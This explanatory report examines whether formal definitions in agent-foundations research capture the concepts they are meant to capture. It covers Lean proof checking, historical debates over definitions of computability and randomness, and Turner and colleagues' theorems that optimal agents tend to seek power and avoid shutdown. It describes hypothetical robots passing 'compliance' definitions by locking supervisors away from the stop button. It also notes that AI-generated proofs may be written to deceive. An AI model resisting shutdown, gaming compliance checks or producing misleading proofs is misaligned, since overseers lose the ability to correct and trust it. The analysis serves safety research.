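# Definitional adequacy in formal agent foundations

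## What a proof checker certifies and what it leaves open

Agent foundations is a line of research within AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Its researchers look for mathematical definitions of ideas such as agency, optimization, power and the willingness to accept shutdown, then try to prove theorems about systems that fit the definitions. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the hope is to first understand agents rigorously, then work out which kinds of aligned system are impossible and what conditions the rest must meet, and eventually design safe architectures on that basis.

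A theorem in this field can go wrong in two ways. Its proof may contain a mistake, which a proof checker can now rule out almost completely. Or its formal definitions may not capture the informal concepts their author had in mind, so that a flawless proof about "power" is about something other than power. This report calls the second problem a failure of definitional adequacy.

### Why the field begins with definitions

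In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes his work as not quite mathematics and not quite science. Scientists look for a theory that matches an observed phenomenon, while mathematicians start from axioms that don't have to match anything. Altair wants to understand agents as they exist in the world, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical, and he says researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study. His model is the theory of computation, where people with a definition that fit could answer important questions without going back to look at machines.

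His earlier post *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes his method. He tries to clear up his own confusion about a concept, writes a formal definition, and checks it against a standing list of examples that includes a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap that keeps the water in, biological evolution and human beings. He turns to theorems after that. He wants proofs to help him understand how systems behave, and is not aiming to build a provably safe AI.

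Rough definitions serve most purposes, but John Wentworth argues in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) that they fail when something optimizes hard against them. Suppose engineers try to stop a device from leaking secrets through stray radio signals by ensuring that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal one. An eavesdropper may still learn something, because zero correlation only excludes linear relationships. (Let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leak be X². The correlation is zero, yet anyone who sees the leak knows whether X is 0.) If the engineers instead require zero mutual information, which holds only when the two signals are statistically independent, the leak reveals nothing about the internal signal. Wentworth calls a formulation that survives such optimization a "True Name", and he thinks alignment needs such formulations for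 goals, optimization, abstraction and much else.

Both conditions in the radio example are mathematically sound. An engineer could correctly prove that the device has zero correlation, and the device could still leak the secret.

Critics accept the proofs but ask what could show a definition to be wrong. The longest reply to Altair's post, from an anonymous commenter, argues that experiments tie a framework to reality, that humans and current AI models are available for testing, and that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that formalizes well. Another commenter, Nate Showell, compares the field to string theory and says he has yet to see it produce testable predictions about real systems. Cole Wyeth replied that he had predicted language models would do reasonably well, without further training, at approximating an idealized method of induction. He reports that they do, though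 he calls the evidence very loose. Altair replied that he constantly worries whether his assumptions match reality, but that after three-odd years he has no theory ready to check. His answer seems fair, but it grants the critics' main point that a definition in this field has to be checked against something outside mathematics.

### Policies, rewards and Markov decision processes

Many of the field's theorems use a standard model of an agent, the Markov decision process (MDP). The world is in one of several states. At each step the agent picks an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action.

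A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. In the model, it describes all of the agent's behaviour.

A reward function assigns a number to each state, which the agent receives whenever it is in that state. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. Distant rewards therefore count almost as much as immediate ones when γ is near 1, and hardly at all when it is near 0.

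Utility is a number that ranks outcomes, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In an MDP, the utility of a run is usually the discounted sum R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states. The expected value of that sum is the value of the policy, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

Suppose a robot has two states, Running and Off. In Running it can choose "work", which keeps it running with probability 0.9 and breaks it, sending it to Off, with probability 0.1. It can also choose "stop", which always sends it to Off. It can never leave Off. The reward is 1 in Running and 0 in Off, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. Starting in Running, always working has a value V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 5.3. Stopping at once has a value of 1, so working is optimal. If the rewards are swapped,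 so that Off gives 1 and Running gives 0, stopping at once has a value of 9 and always working about 4.7, so the optimal robot switches itself off.

The arithmetic is correct, but the model already contains assumptions about what an agent is. The robot's policy sits outside the two states, so nothing that happens in the world can alter the policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) criticizes traditional models of rational action in general for treating the agent as cleanly separate from its environment, when a real agent is a physical system made of parts that the world can modify. Proving a theorem about all MDPs does not establish whether an MDP is a good model of the actual robot.

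### What Lean checks

A proof assistant is software that lets people or programs write mathematics in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. Lean is a widely used proof assistant, and its shared library, Mathlib, held about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in July 2026, according to the lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*.

A Lean file contains definitions, which introduce terms, and theorems, each with a statement and a proof. Authors seldom write out a proof in full. They use tactics, which are short commands that assemble the proof, and increasingly they let a language model propose the tactics. The finished proof then goes to the kernel, a small program (a couple of thousand lines of code, according to the lecture) that accepts or rejects it. The tactics and the language model don't need to be reliable, because their errors can waste time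 but a correct kernel will reject any proof that contains a false step.

Lean lets users declare axioms, which it accepts without proof. It comes with three. One makes logically equivalent propositions equal, one lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection, and one makes related elements equal in a type built by merging them. Users can add more, but Lean's *Axioms* warns that false or mutually inconsistent axioms undermine everything built on them.

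Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which can be written in place of a missing part of a proof. Lean then continues as if that part were there. The placeholder is also an axiom, and according to Lean's documentation it can prove anything. A theorem can therefore look finished while it depends on an unproved lemma in another file. The command `#print axioms` reveals this by listing every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. If the list contains only the three standard axioms, no part of the proof is missing.

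An impossible assumption inside a theorem's statement passes this audit and every other automatic check of its kind. Pechersky and Rute (2022) showed this in an exchange on a Lean discussion forum. Pechersky proved that 3 = 4 from the hypothesis that 1 = 2, and the command reported no axioms. When he instead "proved" 1 = 2 as a separate lemma with `sorry`, the command flagged it. Both results are correct. The first theorem includes its hypothesis and asserts only that if 1 = 2, then 3 = 4, which is true, so there is nothing to flag.

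According to Lean's reference manual, a successful check means that the kernel has accepted a proof of the formal statement, and that the proof follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and the files it imports. The manual also describes stricter checks for proofs that might have been written to deceive, and it includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. In the strictest check, a person writes the statement in a separate trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through Lean's kernel, an independently written checker or both, and confirms that it proves the trusted statement rather than one that only looks similar.

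Even then, the manual lists several things that users must trust, including the soundness of Lean's logic, the tool, the sandbox, and the absence of a bug that affects every checker at once. More engineering can reduce the risk from all of these. It also lists the absence of human error or misleading presentation in the trusted statement, for which the manual can only advise people to read the statement and every definition behind it.

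### Validity, faithfulness and definitional adequacy

A claim such as "a computer has verified that this agent accepts shutdown" combines three questions. The first is validity, or whether the proof establishes the formal statement, which the kernel checks. The second is faithfulness, or whether the formal statement in Lean matches the theorem as written in ordinary mathematical prose. The third is definitional adequacy, or whether the written definition of "accepts shutdown" matches what people mean by the phrase.

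The lecture gives a small example of a faithfulness failure. Someone wants to formalize "every prime greater than 2 is odd" and writes a theorem that takes a number p, assumes that p is prime and that p = 4, and concludes that p is odd. Lean accepts the theorem, which is true because no number meets both assumptions, but it does not express the original sentence. A formal statement can also be partly wrong, if an extra assumption makes it weaker than the original or a missing condition makes it broader.

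The lecture uses "faithfulness" for the whole gap between a formal statement and what the mathematician meant. This does no harm with primes, because "prime" and "odd" have settled definitions and the mathematician's meaning is itself mathematical. Formalizing shutdown takes two steps: defining the concept mathematically, then translating that definition into a formal statement. A perfect translation ensures only that the second step is right. The translation can't strictly be proved faithful either, since mathematical prose is partly informal, but competent readers can usually agree on whether two mathematical statements match. They can translate the Lean text back into English and compare, or prove a few easy consequences that the original should have. Mistakes do get through, and researchers have begun to measure how often.

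Definitional adequacy is harder to certify, and better software will not change that, because a theorem relates formal expressions only to each other, while adequacy depends on how a formal expression compares with an idea in people's heads. Suppose D is a formal property and somebody wants to prove in Lean that D captures the idea of accepting correction. The statement to prove would presumably be "a system has D if and only if it has C", where C stands for accepting correction. But C must also be a formal property for Lean to check the proof. The theorem would then show that two definitions agree, leaving open whether C captures the idea. Adding a further definition E would raise the same question about E.

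Proofs can still help people assess whether a definition is adequate. If people start from different intuitions and arrive at provably equivalent definitions, that is some reason to think they were after the same thing. A proof can also count against a definition. If someone proves that D holds of a system that everyone would call defiant, few people will go on defending D. In both cases, people still have to judge what the proved result implies about the definition's adequacy. Wentworth's "acid test" for a definition also combines proof with judgment. He asks for a demonstration, "both empirically and mathematically", that systems which satisfy the definition also have the other properties one expects of the concept, and those expectations have to come from outside Lean.

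### Two invented safety theorems

Here is a complete Lean file with a safety theorem in it.

```lean
inductive State
  | running
  | off
  | fire

def Harmful (_ : State) : Prop := False

theorem never_harmful (path : Nat → State) (t : Nat) :
    ¬ Harmful (path t) :=
  fun h => h
```

The opening lines list three states, one of which is a fire. The definition of `Harmful` is then false for every state. The theorem is that, on every path through the states, the state at every time t is not harmful. This holds even for a robot that sets the building alight at the first step and leaves it burning. The theorem's proof is one line long, contains no `sorry` and uses no axioms.

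This problem is easy to spot when the whole example fits on one screen. It is easier to miss in a project with several hundred definitions, where `Harmful` might be a stub that a colleague meant to fill in later, while the theorem's name goes into the project's summary. A quick check is to look for a path that would violate the conclusion. Here none exists, so the theorem places no constraint on behaviour.

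That test fails to catch the next example. A team wants to show that a robot obeys its stop button. Let p be the probability that the supervisor presses the button during a run, and r the probability that the supervisor presses it and the robot keeps going. The team defines the defiance rate as r/p, the share of presses that the robot ignores, and calls a policy compliant if the rate is at most 0.01. This definition looks sensible, and it rules out some policies. For example, if the supervisor presses the button in 20% of runs and the robot ignores the press in 0.4% of runs, the rate is 0.02 and the robot fails.

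Suppose a policy first locks the door to the control room, so the supervisor never reaches the button and p = r = 0. On paper, the defiance rate r/p is then undefined, and the definition does not apply. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero by convention, so the defiance rate is 0, which is below 0.01, and Lean will accept a proof that the robot is compliant. The formula in the file looks exactly like the formula in the paper. Requiring an obedience rate (p − r)/p of at least 0.99 would be equivalent on paper, but in Lean the same robot would fail, since its obedience rate would also be 0.

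Such conventions also cause trouble in real projects. The lecture describes a formalization that used exp(½ log x) to represent the square root of x. This works for positive x, but Mathlib sets log 0 to 0, so at x = 0 the expression equals 1 instead of 0. The project solved this by letting expressions have no value outside their proper domains and choosing a different expression for x = 0.

The robot's team can make a similar repair by defining a policy as compliant if r/p is at most 0.01 whenever p is greater than 0. The Lean text and the written text then agree everywhere, so the formalization is faithful. But the robot that locks the door still passes, because for that robot p is never greater than 0 and the condition never applies. The problem is now in the team's idea of compliance, which counts only the presses that happen. To rule out locking the door, they would need a clause about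 how often the supervisor would have pressed the button if the robot had left the door alone, and somebody would have to define "would have", which is another informal idea.

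## How formal definitions have won or lost acceptance

Mathematicians were arguing about whether formal definitions fit the concepts they were meant to capture long before anyone worried about shutting down robots. In the 1930s, logicians looked for an exact counterpart of "calculable by following rules" and found one that nearly all logicians still accept. In the same years, probabilists tried to define a random sequence exactly, and a theorem seriously weakened the case for the leading definition.

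### How Turing's definition of computability won

*The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) describes an effective method as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity, and that gives the result after finitely many steps. Long multiplication is an example. In the 1920s David Hilbert and his colleagues wanted an effective method for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some") is provable. Someone could show that such a method exists by writing it down, but proving that none exists requires saying what all possible methods have in common, and the informal description is too loose for that.

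*A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis* (Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) describes how an early candidate for a definition of the calculable functions failed. In 1923 Thoralf Skolem introduced the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those that a program can compute using only loops whose length is fixed before they start. For some time people thought that these were all the calculable functions. Then in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that a person can calculate by rote but that grows too fast to be primitive recursive.

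Alonzo Church proposed a wider class in 1936, identifying the calculable functions with the recursive functions. He and Stephen Kleene proved that these are the same as the λ-definable functions, whose values can be computed by repeated substitution. Church presented the proposal as a definition, and Emil Post complained that doing so "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". According to a letter from Church, Kurt Gödel regarded the λ-definability proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and he also doubted that his own concept of recursion covered every case.

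Alan Turing, who published in the same year, started from a person calculating by writing symbols in squares on paper. The person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, see only a limited number of squares at once, and shift attention only a limited distance at a time. Only finitely many states of mind matter, and the current state and the symbols in view determine what the person does next. Every operation breaks down into steps that change at most one symbol.

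Turing then described a machine with a paper tape that can reproduce or simulate each of these features. A simpler machine, which looks at one square at a time and moves one square at a time, can do the same work in more steps. So if the list of features is right, this simpler machine, now known as a Turing machine, can carry out any calculation a person can do by rote. That conclusion is Turing's version of the Church-Turing thesis.

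Turing also proved that his machines compute exactly the λ-definable functions. Although the two definitions pick out the same class, Gödel accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's formulation, which he called correct "beyond any doubt". Turing added a way to get from the informal idea to the formal one, since a reader can check whether each item on his list is true of someone calculating. Church had an argument too, but at the crucial step he took "effectively calculable rule" to mean "recursive rule", which is very close to what he needed to show.

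Even Turing's list is open to doubt. Gödel later objected that a mind keeps developing, so the number of its states might grow without limit.

The equivalence proofs are another kind of evidence. Logicians have since added several more models of calculation, and all of them define the same functions. But Georg Kreisel asked, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" If every model rests on the same mistake, their agreement proves nothing. Dershowitz and Gurevich call the evidence from equivalence weak and rate Turing's analysis far above it. That seems a little harsh, since anyone who built a new model could have found a calculable function outside the class, and nobody has.

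A definition can fit one concept very well and miss a related concept with almost the same name. These definitions were written to capture what a person can calculate by rote, and the computer scientist Allen Newell read too much into their agreement when he took it to show what machines in general can do. Robin Gandy, Turing's student, pointed out that some imaginary machines obeying Newton's laws, with messengers that travel at unlimited speed, could compute things that Turing machines cannot.

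### Can anyone prove that a definition is right?

Dershowitz and Gurevich claim to have proved Church's thesis from four postulates about algorithms:

1. An algorithm takes each valid input through a sequence of states.
2. The states are logical structures, and renaming the objects in them makes no difference.
3. A fixed, finite description governs every transition from one state to the next.
4. Only undeniably computable operations are available at the start.

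From these they prove that any numerical function that such a system computes, starting with only basic arithmetic, is partial recursive (the calculation may never finish for some inputs).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that their theorem does not mention effective calculability. It supports Church's thesis only for someone who accepts that the postulates describe effective calculation, which is another unproved thesis of the same sort. Saul Kripke's 2013 argument has a similar weakness. He derives the thesis from one of Gödel's theorems, but only by assuming that calculation is a form of deduction and that first-order logic can express every step.

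The doubt does move to the axioms, but moving it there can still be useful. Readers can more easily judge whether a finite description governs each step of a calculation than whether "recursive" means "calculable", and a reader who disagrees can say which postulate is wrong. Turing, whose argument also rests on a list of assumptions, described the status of such a thesis as "something between a theorem and a definition".

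Half of the Church-Turing thesis is hardly in doubt. A person can follow a Turing machine's program by rote, so every function that such a machine computes is effectively calculable. Elliott Mendelson said this proof was as clear as any he had seen in mathematics, even though it involves an informal concept. That concept prevents a proof assistant from checking the proof, but mathematicians accept it.

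In 1967, Kreisel published an argument about logical validity that used claims of this kind. It is now called a squeezing argument. Informally, an argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every possible situation where its premises are true. The textbook definition considers only situations that form a set, so a sceptic might worry that an argument could hold in all of those and fail in some situation too large to be a set. Kreisel answered this worry in three steps.

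1. If an argument has a proof in a standard system of first-order logic, it is informally valid, because each rule plainly preserves truth.
2. If an argument is informally valid, it meets the textbook definition, because the textbook situations are among all the possible ones.
3. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every argument that meets the textbook definition has a proof in the system.

The informal concept therefore lies between two formal ones. The theorem shows that these two coincide, so the informal concept must coincide with them too.

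To squeeze "accepts shutdown" in this way, someone would need a strict condition that everyone agrees is sufficient for accepting shutdown and a looser one that everyone agrees is necessary. They would then have to prove the two conditions equivalent. Even if that proof failed, they would learn which systems remain in dispute.

### How a theorem refuted a definition of randomness

Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen (2009), in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, trace the modern search for a definition to a 1919 article by the applied mathematician Richard von Mises. He wanted probability theory to study infinite random sequences as geometry studies lines and planes. For a fair coin, with heads written as 1 and tails as 0, his definition has two conditions:

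1. The share of 1s among the first N tosses approaches 1/2 as N grows.
2. The same is true of every infinite subsequence that a selection rule picks out. A selection rule decides whether to include a toss by looking only at the tosses before it.

The sequence 101010… meets the first condition but not the second, because a rule that selects tosses 1, 3, 5 and so on picks out only 1s. A gambler who bet only on those tosses would always win. Von Mises meant his second condition to exclude every such betting system.

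The definition also has to specify which rules count. If any mathematical function of the earlier tosses is allowed, no sequence is random, since for each sequence some function happens to pick out exactly its 1s. Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper in effect proposed allowing only rules that check whether the last few tosses match a fixed pattern. An algorithm can easily generate sequences that count as random under those rules, and von Mises refused to call a predictable sequence random. Abraham Wald then showed that suitable sequences exist for any countable collection of rules, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In 1940 Church proposed using the computable rules, so the new definition of computability helped make the definition of randomness exact.

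By then Jean Ville had found a problem that no choice of rules could solve. He proved, in a theorem published in full in 1939, that for every countable collection of selection rules, some sequence meets both of von Mises's conditions but its 1s never outnumber its 0s. *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville* (Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein, 2006) gives a short proof, which is simplest when there are finitely many rules. In that case, each toss is 0 if the exact set of rules that would select it has come up an even number of times before, and 1 if that set has come up an odd number of times.

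Suppose there are two rules, "select every toss" and "select every toss that follows a 1". Only the first rule selects toss 1. That set of selecting rules has not come up before, so the toss is 0. The set comes up a second time at toss 2, so the toss is 1. Both rules select toss 3, and this set is new, so the toss is 0. Continuing in this way gives 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on.

For any given set of rules, the tosses selected by all of those rules and no others alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. Each 1 is therefore paired with an earlier 0, so the 1s never outnumber the 0s. The tosses that a single rule selects combine finitely many of these alternating sequences, so the share of 1s among them approaches 1/2, as von Mises required.

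With infinitely many rules, the recipe might write only 0s, because each toss could bring a set of rules that has never come up before. Lieb and colleagues avoid this by counting a rule alongside later rules only after it has come up often enough without them.

When a fair coin is tossed forever, the share of 1s will, with probability one, rise above 1/2 and fall below it infinitely often. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how large the swings become. Ville's sequence meets the definition of randomness but violates that law.

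Adding a rule that selects a toss whenever the earlier 0s and 1s are equal in number does not save the definition, because Ville's theorem also applies to the enlarged collection of rules. If the 1s never lead, every toss the new rule selects comes up 0, which looks like a failure of the second condition. But when the collection contains just "select every toss" and the new rule, the recipe gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, where the counts are never equal after the first toss. The new rule therefore selects only the first toss, which doesn't violate von Mises's condition because that condition concerns only infinite subsequences.

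Ville's own remedy was to test sequences with betting strategies, which he called martingales. A gambler starts with one unit of money and may bet any part of their current capital on each toss. A sequence passes if the gambler's capital stays bounded. This test is stronger than a frequency count. Suppose the 0s never fall behind the 1s and their lead grows without limit, but slowly enough that the share of 1s still approaches 1/2. A frequency count shows nothing wrong, yet a gambler who bets one unit on 0 every time never goes broke and wins an unlimited amount. Ville showed that for every property with probability zero, some strategy makes unlimited money on every sequence that has it.

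The theorem did not end the argument at once. At a conference in Geneva in 1937, where Maurice Fréchet presented Ville's objection, Wald protested that people who used to criticize the theory for excluding some sequences were now criticizing it for excluding too few. He questioned whether every long-run law deserved the same status as the convergence of frequencies, and he judged a theory of probability by whether it covered the important applications. William Feller, reviewing Ville's first announcement, could not see why anyone would want to prove such a thing. According to Lieb and colleagues, Michiel van Lambalgen later discussed whether the theorem is as devastating as people generally believe. The mathematics was not in dispute, but the theorem refutes the definition only for someone who thinks that a random sequence must obey the law of the iterated logarithm, as most people who understand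 the law probably do.

### Martin-Löf's replacement

An obvious repair fails because it makes no sequence random. It calls a sequence random if it has every property that a fair coin's record has with probability one. For any particular sequence, being different from that sequence is such a property, and the sequence itself lacks it.

In the mid-1960s Per Martin-Löf solved this by considering only the exceptions that a program can detect. A test is a program that, for each n, lists finite strings such that a fair coin's record has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ of starting with one of them. A sequence fails the test if, for every n, it starts with a string on the nth list. For example, if the nth list contains only a string of n zeros, the sequence 000… fails. A sequence is random if it passes every test. Because there are only countably many programs, a fair coin produces a random sequence with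 probability one. Ville's sequences are not random, because they fail tests based on the law of the iterated logarithm.

Bienvenu and colleagues report that in the 1970s Claus-Peter Schnorr, Leonid Levin and others worked out how definitions based on tests, betting strategies and incompressibility relate to each other. Suitable versions of all three give the same class of random sequences. But the agreement is less complete than it was for computability. Schnorr thought Martin-Löf's tests were not computable enough, because the exact probability of a list need not be computable, and he proposed a stricter test that leads to a different class of random sequences. Terwijn, in *The Mathematical Foundations of Randomness*, treats both definitions as the culmination of the theory that von Mises began.

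### Carnap's four criteria

Ville and Wald disagreed partly about what a definition is for. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out a general account of this in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called the replacement of a vague concept by an exact one "explication", and gave four criteria for a good replacement:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one.
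- Exactness: there are explicit rules for using it.
- Fruitfulness: it helps people to state many general laws or theorems.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Carnap did not require a formal definition to match the everyday concept exactly. The everyday word "fish" once covered whales, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept because they could say more about the animals it covers. By Carnap's standards, Wald had a respectable case for keeping a simple definition that served its applications and accepting a few odd sequences. When Wald offered a stronger version that excluded those sequences, Fréchet objected that it lost the simplicity that had made von Mises's idea attractive.

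The criteria explain less well why Gödel preferred Turing's definition of computability to Church's. Both definitions are exact and cover the same functions, but Turing gave people a better reason to believe that these are the functions we informally call computable.

Carnap's tolerance for definitions that depart from ordinary usage also suits zoology better than safety. A definition of compliance that wrongly covers a robot that locks its supervisor out of the control room doesn't protect the supervisor, however elegant it is.

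### Wentworth's criterion and how to test it

Wentworth has a stricter criterion for alignment, that a definition should survive hard optimization. In *Why Agent Foundations?* he illustrates the danger with a story about a Soviet nail factory. The factory made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and nails more like lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight instead.

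The history of definitions of randomness is a precedent for this criterion. Each definition requires a random sequence to withstand a class of opponents. Von Mises considered gamblers who could only choose when to bet. Ville also let them vary their stakes, and Martin-Löf considered every test that a program could carry out. Ville used his stronger opponents to show that von Mises's definition was inadequate, and his argument was mathematical, so it needed no evidence from actual betting.

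A proof can test a definition in advance, provided someone can describe the opponents. In Wentworth's radio example, the proof that a statistically independent leak reveals nothing holds for every eavesdropper, however clever. But it covers only the leak that the engineers have modelled. One commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* points out that a device might also give away information through its vibrations, which nobody thought to include.

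Another commenter objects that no finite sample can confirm zero mutual information, and that a physical device would never achieve exactly zero anyway. Wentworth replies that small errors are harmless if they stay small. Let U be what people really want and V the formal stand-in, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If x is the option that maximizes V and y the option that maximizes U, then

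U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε.

If V is within ε of U in every situation, maximizing V achieves a value of U at most 2ε below the maximum. This guarantee can fail if V is close to U in familiar situations but far from it elsewhere. The bound must therefore hold even in situations that no person has examined and that a strong optimizer might seek out. For a concept such as corrigibility, nobody has a formula for U from which to prove the bound.

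The alternative is to use whatever optimizers are available to search for systems that satisfy the definition but are plainly not what anyone meant. Finding one refutes the definition, but if the search fails, a more capable optimizer might still find one. Someone also has to recognize a bad result, and Wentworth himself warns that strong optimization can produce things that look good to people but are not. So nobody can run the whole test in advance for an informal concept.

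When a commenter argued that robustness to optimization is a consequence of having the right definition and not what makes it right, Wentworth largely agreed, adding that it might be a sufficient condition. He also looks for stable relations between concepts. People could measure force by how far a spring stretches, but he thinks the main reason to trust the modern concept is that force reliably equals mass times acceleration in experiments. For mathematical concepts, the reason is usually a proof of such a relation.

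### Kinds of evidence

People have used the following kinds of evidence for and against definitions:

- A derivation from the informal concept, with assumptions that readers can judge one by one, like Turing's account of a person calculating.
- Agreement between definitions that started from different ideas. It counts for less if they could share a mistake.
- A record of cases that the definition sorts correctly. One clear misfit, such as Ackermann's function, can outweigh many successes.
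- A theorem that something meeting the definition lacks a property people expect of the concept, if they agree that the property is essential.
- A squeeze between a condition that is plainly sufficient and one that is plainly necessary.
- Useful theorems and stable relations with other concepts.
- Resistance to optimization, either proved for a stated class of opponents or observed under attacks of a known strength.

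## The 2021 power-seeking theorems and their definition of power

In 2008 Steve Omohundro conjectured that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever their goals. Nick Bostrom later stated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis: some means, such as survival or resources, serve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Critics suspected that the idea was just a projection of human ambitions onto machines.

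Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to settle the dispute with theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which first appeared in 2019. The results below come from the much revised version they published in 2021.

The theorems depend on formal substitutes for three phrases. A "highly intelligent agent" is one that follows an optimal policy in a Markov decision process. "Power" is a number, written POWER. "Most goals" is defined by counting the ways to rearrange rewards among states.

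### What POWER measures

Turner and colleagues start from the view, held by some philosophers, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, a reward function R can represent a goal. The optimal value V*(s) is the value of an optimal policy starting in state s, so it measures how well the agent can achieve that goal from s. Averaging V*(s) over many reward functions gives a first attempt at measuring power.

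This average has two faults. It includes the reward in s itself, which the agent collects whatever it does, so the definition subtracts R(s). It also tends to grow without limit as the discount rate γ approaches 1, because the weights on the rewards, 1 + γ + γ² + …, add up to 1/(1 − γ). After the subtraction the remaining weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1. The result is

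POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over reward functions of [V*(s) − R(s)].

In words, POWER is the best weighted average of future rewards that the agent can get from s, averaged over goals.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. From s the agent can move to any one of k absorbing states, which are states it can never leave. Its best plan is to go to the one with the highest reward, M, and stay there. This gives

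V*(s) = R(s) + γM + γ²M + … = R(s) + γM/(1 − γ).

Subtracting R(s) and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves M at every discount rate. The probability that all k rewards are below x is xᵏ, so the average of M is the integral of 1 − xᵏ from 0 to 1, which is k/(k + 1). POWER is therefore 1/2 with one reachable absorbing state, 2/3 with two, and 3/4 with three.

POWER also depends on what the agent can do in the states it reaches. In the paper's main example, an agent in the right-hand room can stay in either of two states, and its POWER is 2/3. An agent in the left-hand room also has two states, but it can stay only in the one where it starts. It must return from the other after one step, so even if it prefers that state, it can be there only half the time. Its POWER is 7/12 when γ is near 1, which matches the intuition that the right-hand room offers more.

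The paper also describes a case where POWER gives the wrong answer. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win the lottery. The paper makes the problem precise with an environment that has 10^(10^10) actions. One junction leads to two absorbing states, and half of the actions lead to each. Another junction leads to three, but two of those can be reached only by a single action each. With uniform rewards, POWER is 2/3 at the first junction and 3/4 at the second. However, an agent that has not found the two rare actions can reach only one absorbing state from the second junction, so it would do better at the first.

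Turner and colleagues therefore offer a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows about, though their main theorems still use the optimal policy.

Another difficulty is that POWER depends on which reward functions are averaged. If the only reward function is one that rewards being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Anyone who claims that survival brings more POWER than shutdown must therefore specify the reward functions.

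### Counting goals by rearranging rewards

Turner and colleagues avoid picking a distribution of goals. They take any reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, which produces a set of reward functions called its orbit. A comparison such as "s has at least as much POWER as s′" holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions give s strictly more POWER as give s′ strictly more. The same definition works for probability distributions over reward functions, which express uncertainty about an agent's goal.

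For example, suppose an agent can move to one of three absorbing states, Off, A or B, and its discount rate is so close to 1 that only the final state matters. Its rewards are 3 for Off, 2 for A and 1 for B, so it should switch itself off. Of the six ways to assign these rewards to the three states, two give Off the highest reward and four give it to A or B. Most rearrangements of a goal that favours shutdown therefore favour staying on.

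"Most" is a little misleading, since the definition is satisfied even if exactly half of the orbit agrees. The count also weights every rearrangement equally, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some than others.

### The two main results

An option, in these theorems, is a pattern of discounted visits to states that some policy can produce. The options at s contain a copy of the options at s′ if swapping certain pairs of states turns every option at s′ into an option at s. In the two-room example, swapping each left-hand state with its counterpart on the right turns everything the agent can do on the left into something it can do on the right. Slightly simplified, the main results are:

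1. **More options give more POWER.** If the options at s contain a copy of the options at s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward functions, at every discount rate.
2. **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Suppose the options after action a contain a copy of the options after action b, and the agent can reach the states involved only by choosing a or b now. Then a is optimal at least as often as b, counting over rearrangements, at every discount rate.

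If s or a offers an extra option that is best for some goal, the reverse comparison fails, so the advantage is strict.

The proof swaps the rewards of each left-hand state and its counterpart on the right. If a reward function makes the left-hand room strictly better, the swap makes the right-hand room strictly better instead. This is because the agent can then get on the right whatever it could get on the left before, while on the left it can get only what some right-hand option used to give, which was less. Swapping again restores the original rewards, so different left-favouring functions always become different right-favouring ones. At least as many functions therefore favour the right as the left.

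This argument is attractive because it requires no assumptions about what the agent wants, but it applies only when the environment contains an exact copy, and few do. Turner and colleagues therefore prove another theorem for agents that maximize average reward over the long run (the case γ = 1). It compares only the patterns of behaviour that agents can settle into, regardless of how they get there. If one set of these patterns contains a copy of another, and neither set overlaps with the remaining possibilities, agents tend to end up in the larger set.

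Randomness can break even this weaker condition. One critic gives the example of a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost moves at random. If Pac-Man runs into a ghost now, the game ends in one particular state. If he survives, he can't be sure of reaching any particular final state, because each one includes the ghost's random position. Swapping states cannot turn a certain outcome into a mixture of outcomes, so the theorem doesn't apply, although Pac-Man clearly has more options if he survives. Turner and colleagues say that irregular randomness can make the condition hard to meet, and they leave near-copies to future work.

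The result about shutdown follows from the long-run theorem. Suppose shutdown is a single absorbing state and the agent could settle in several other states instead. Shutdown is optimal only if no other long-run pattern gives more reward on average, and for most rearrangements of the rewards, some other pattern does. Since the agent can't return from shutdown, it has to avoid that state completely to get the higher average. In the paper's example from ordinary Pac-Man, going left means immediate death, while other directions lead to thousands of long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour not going left, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

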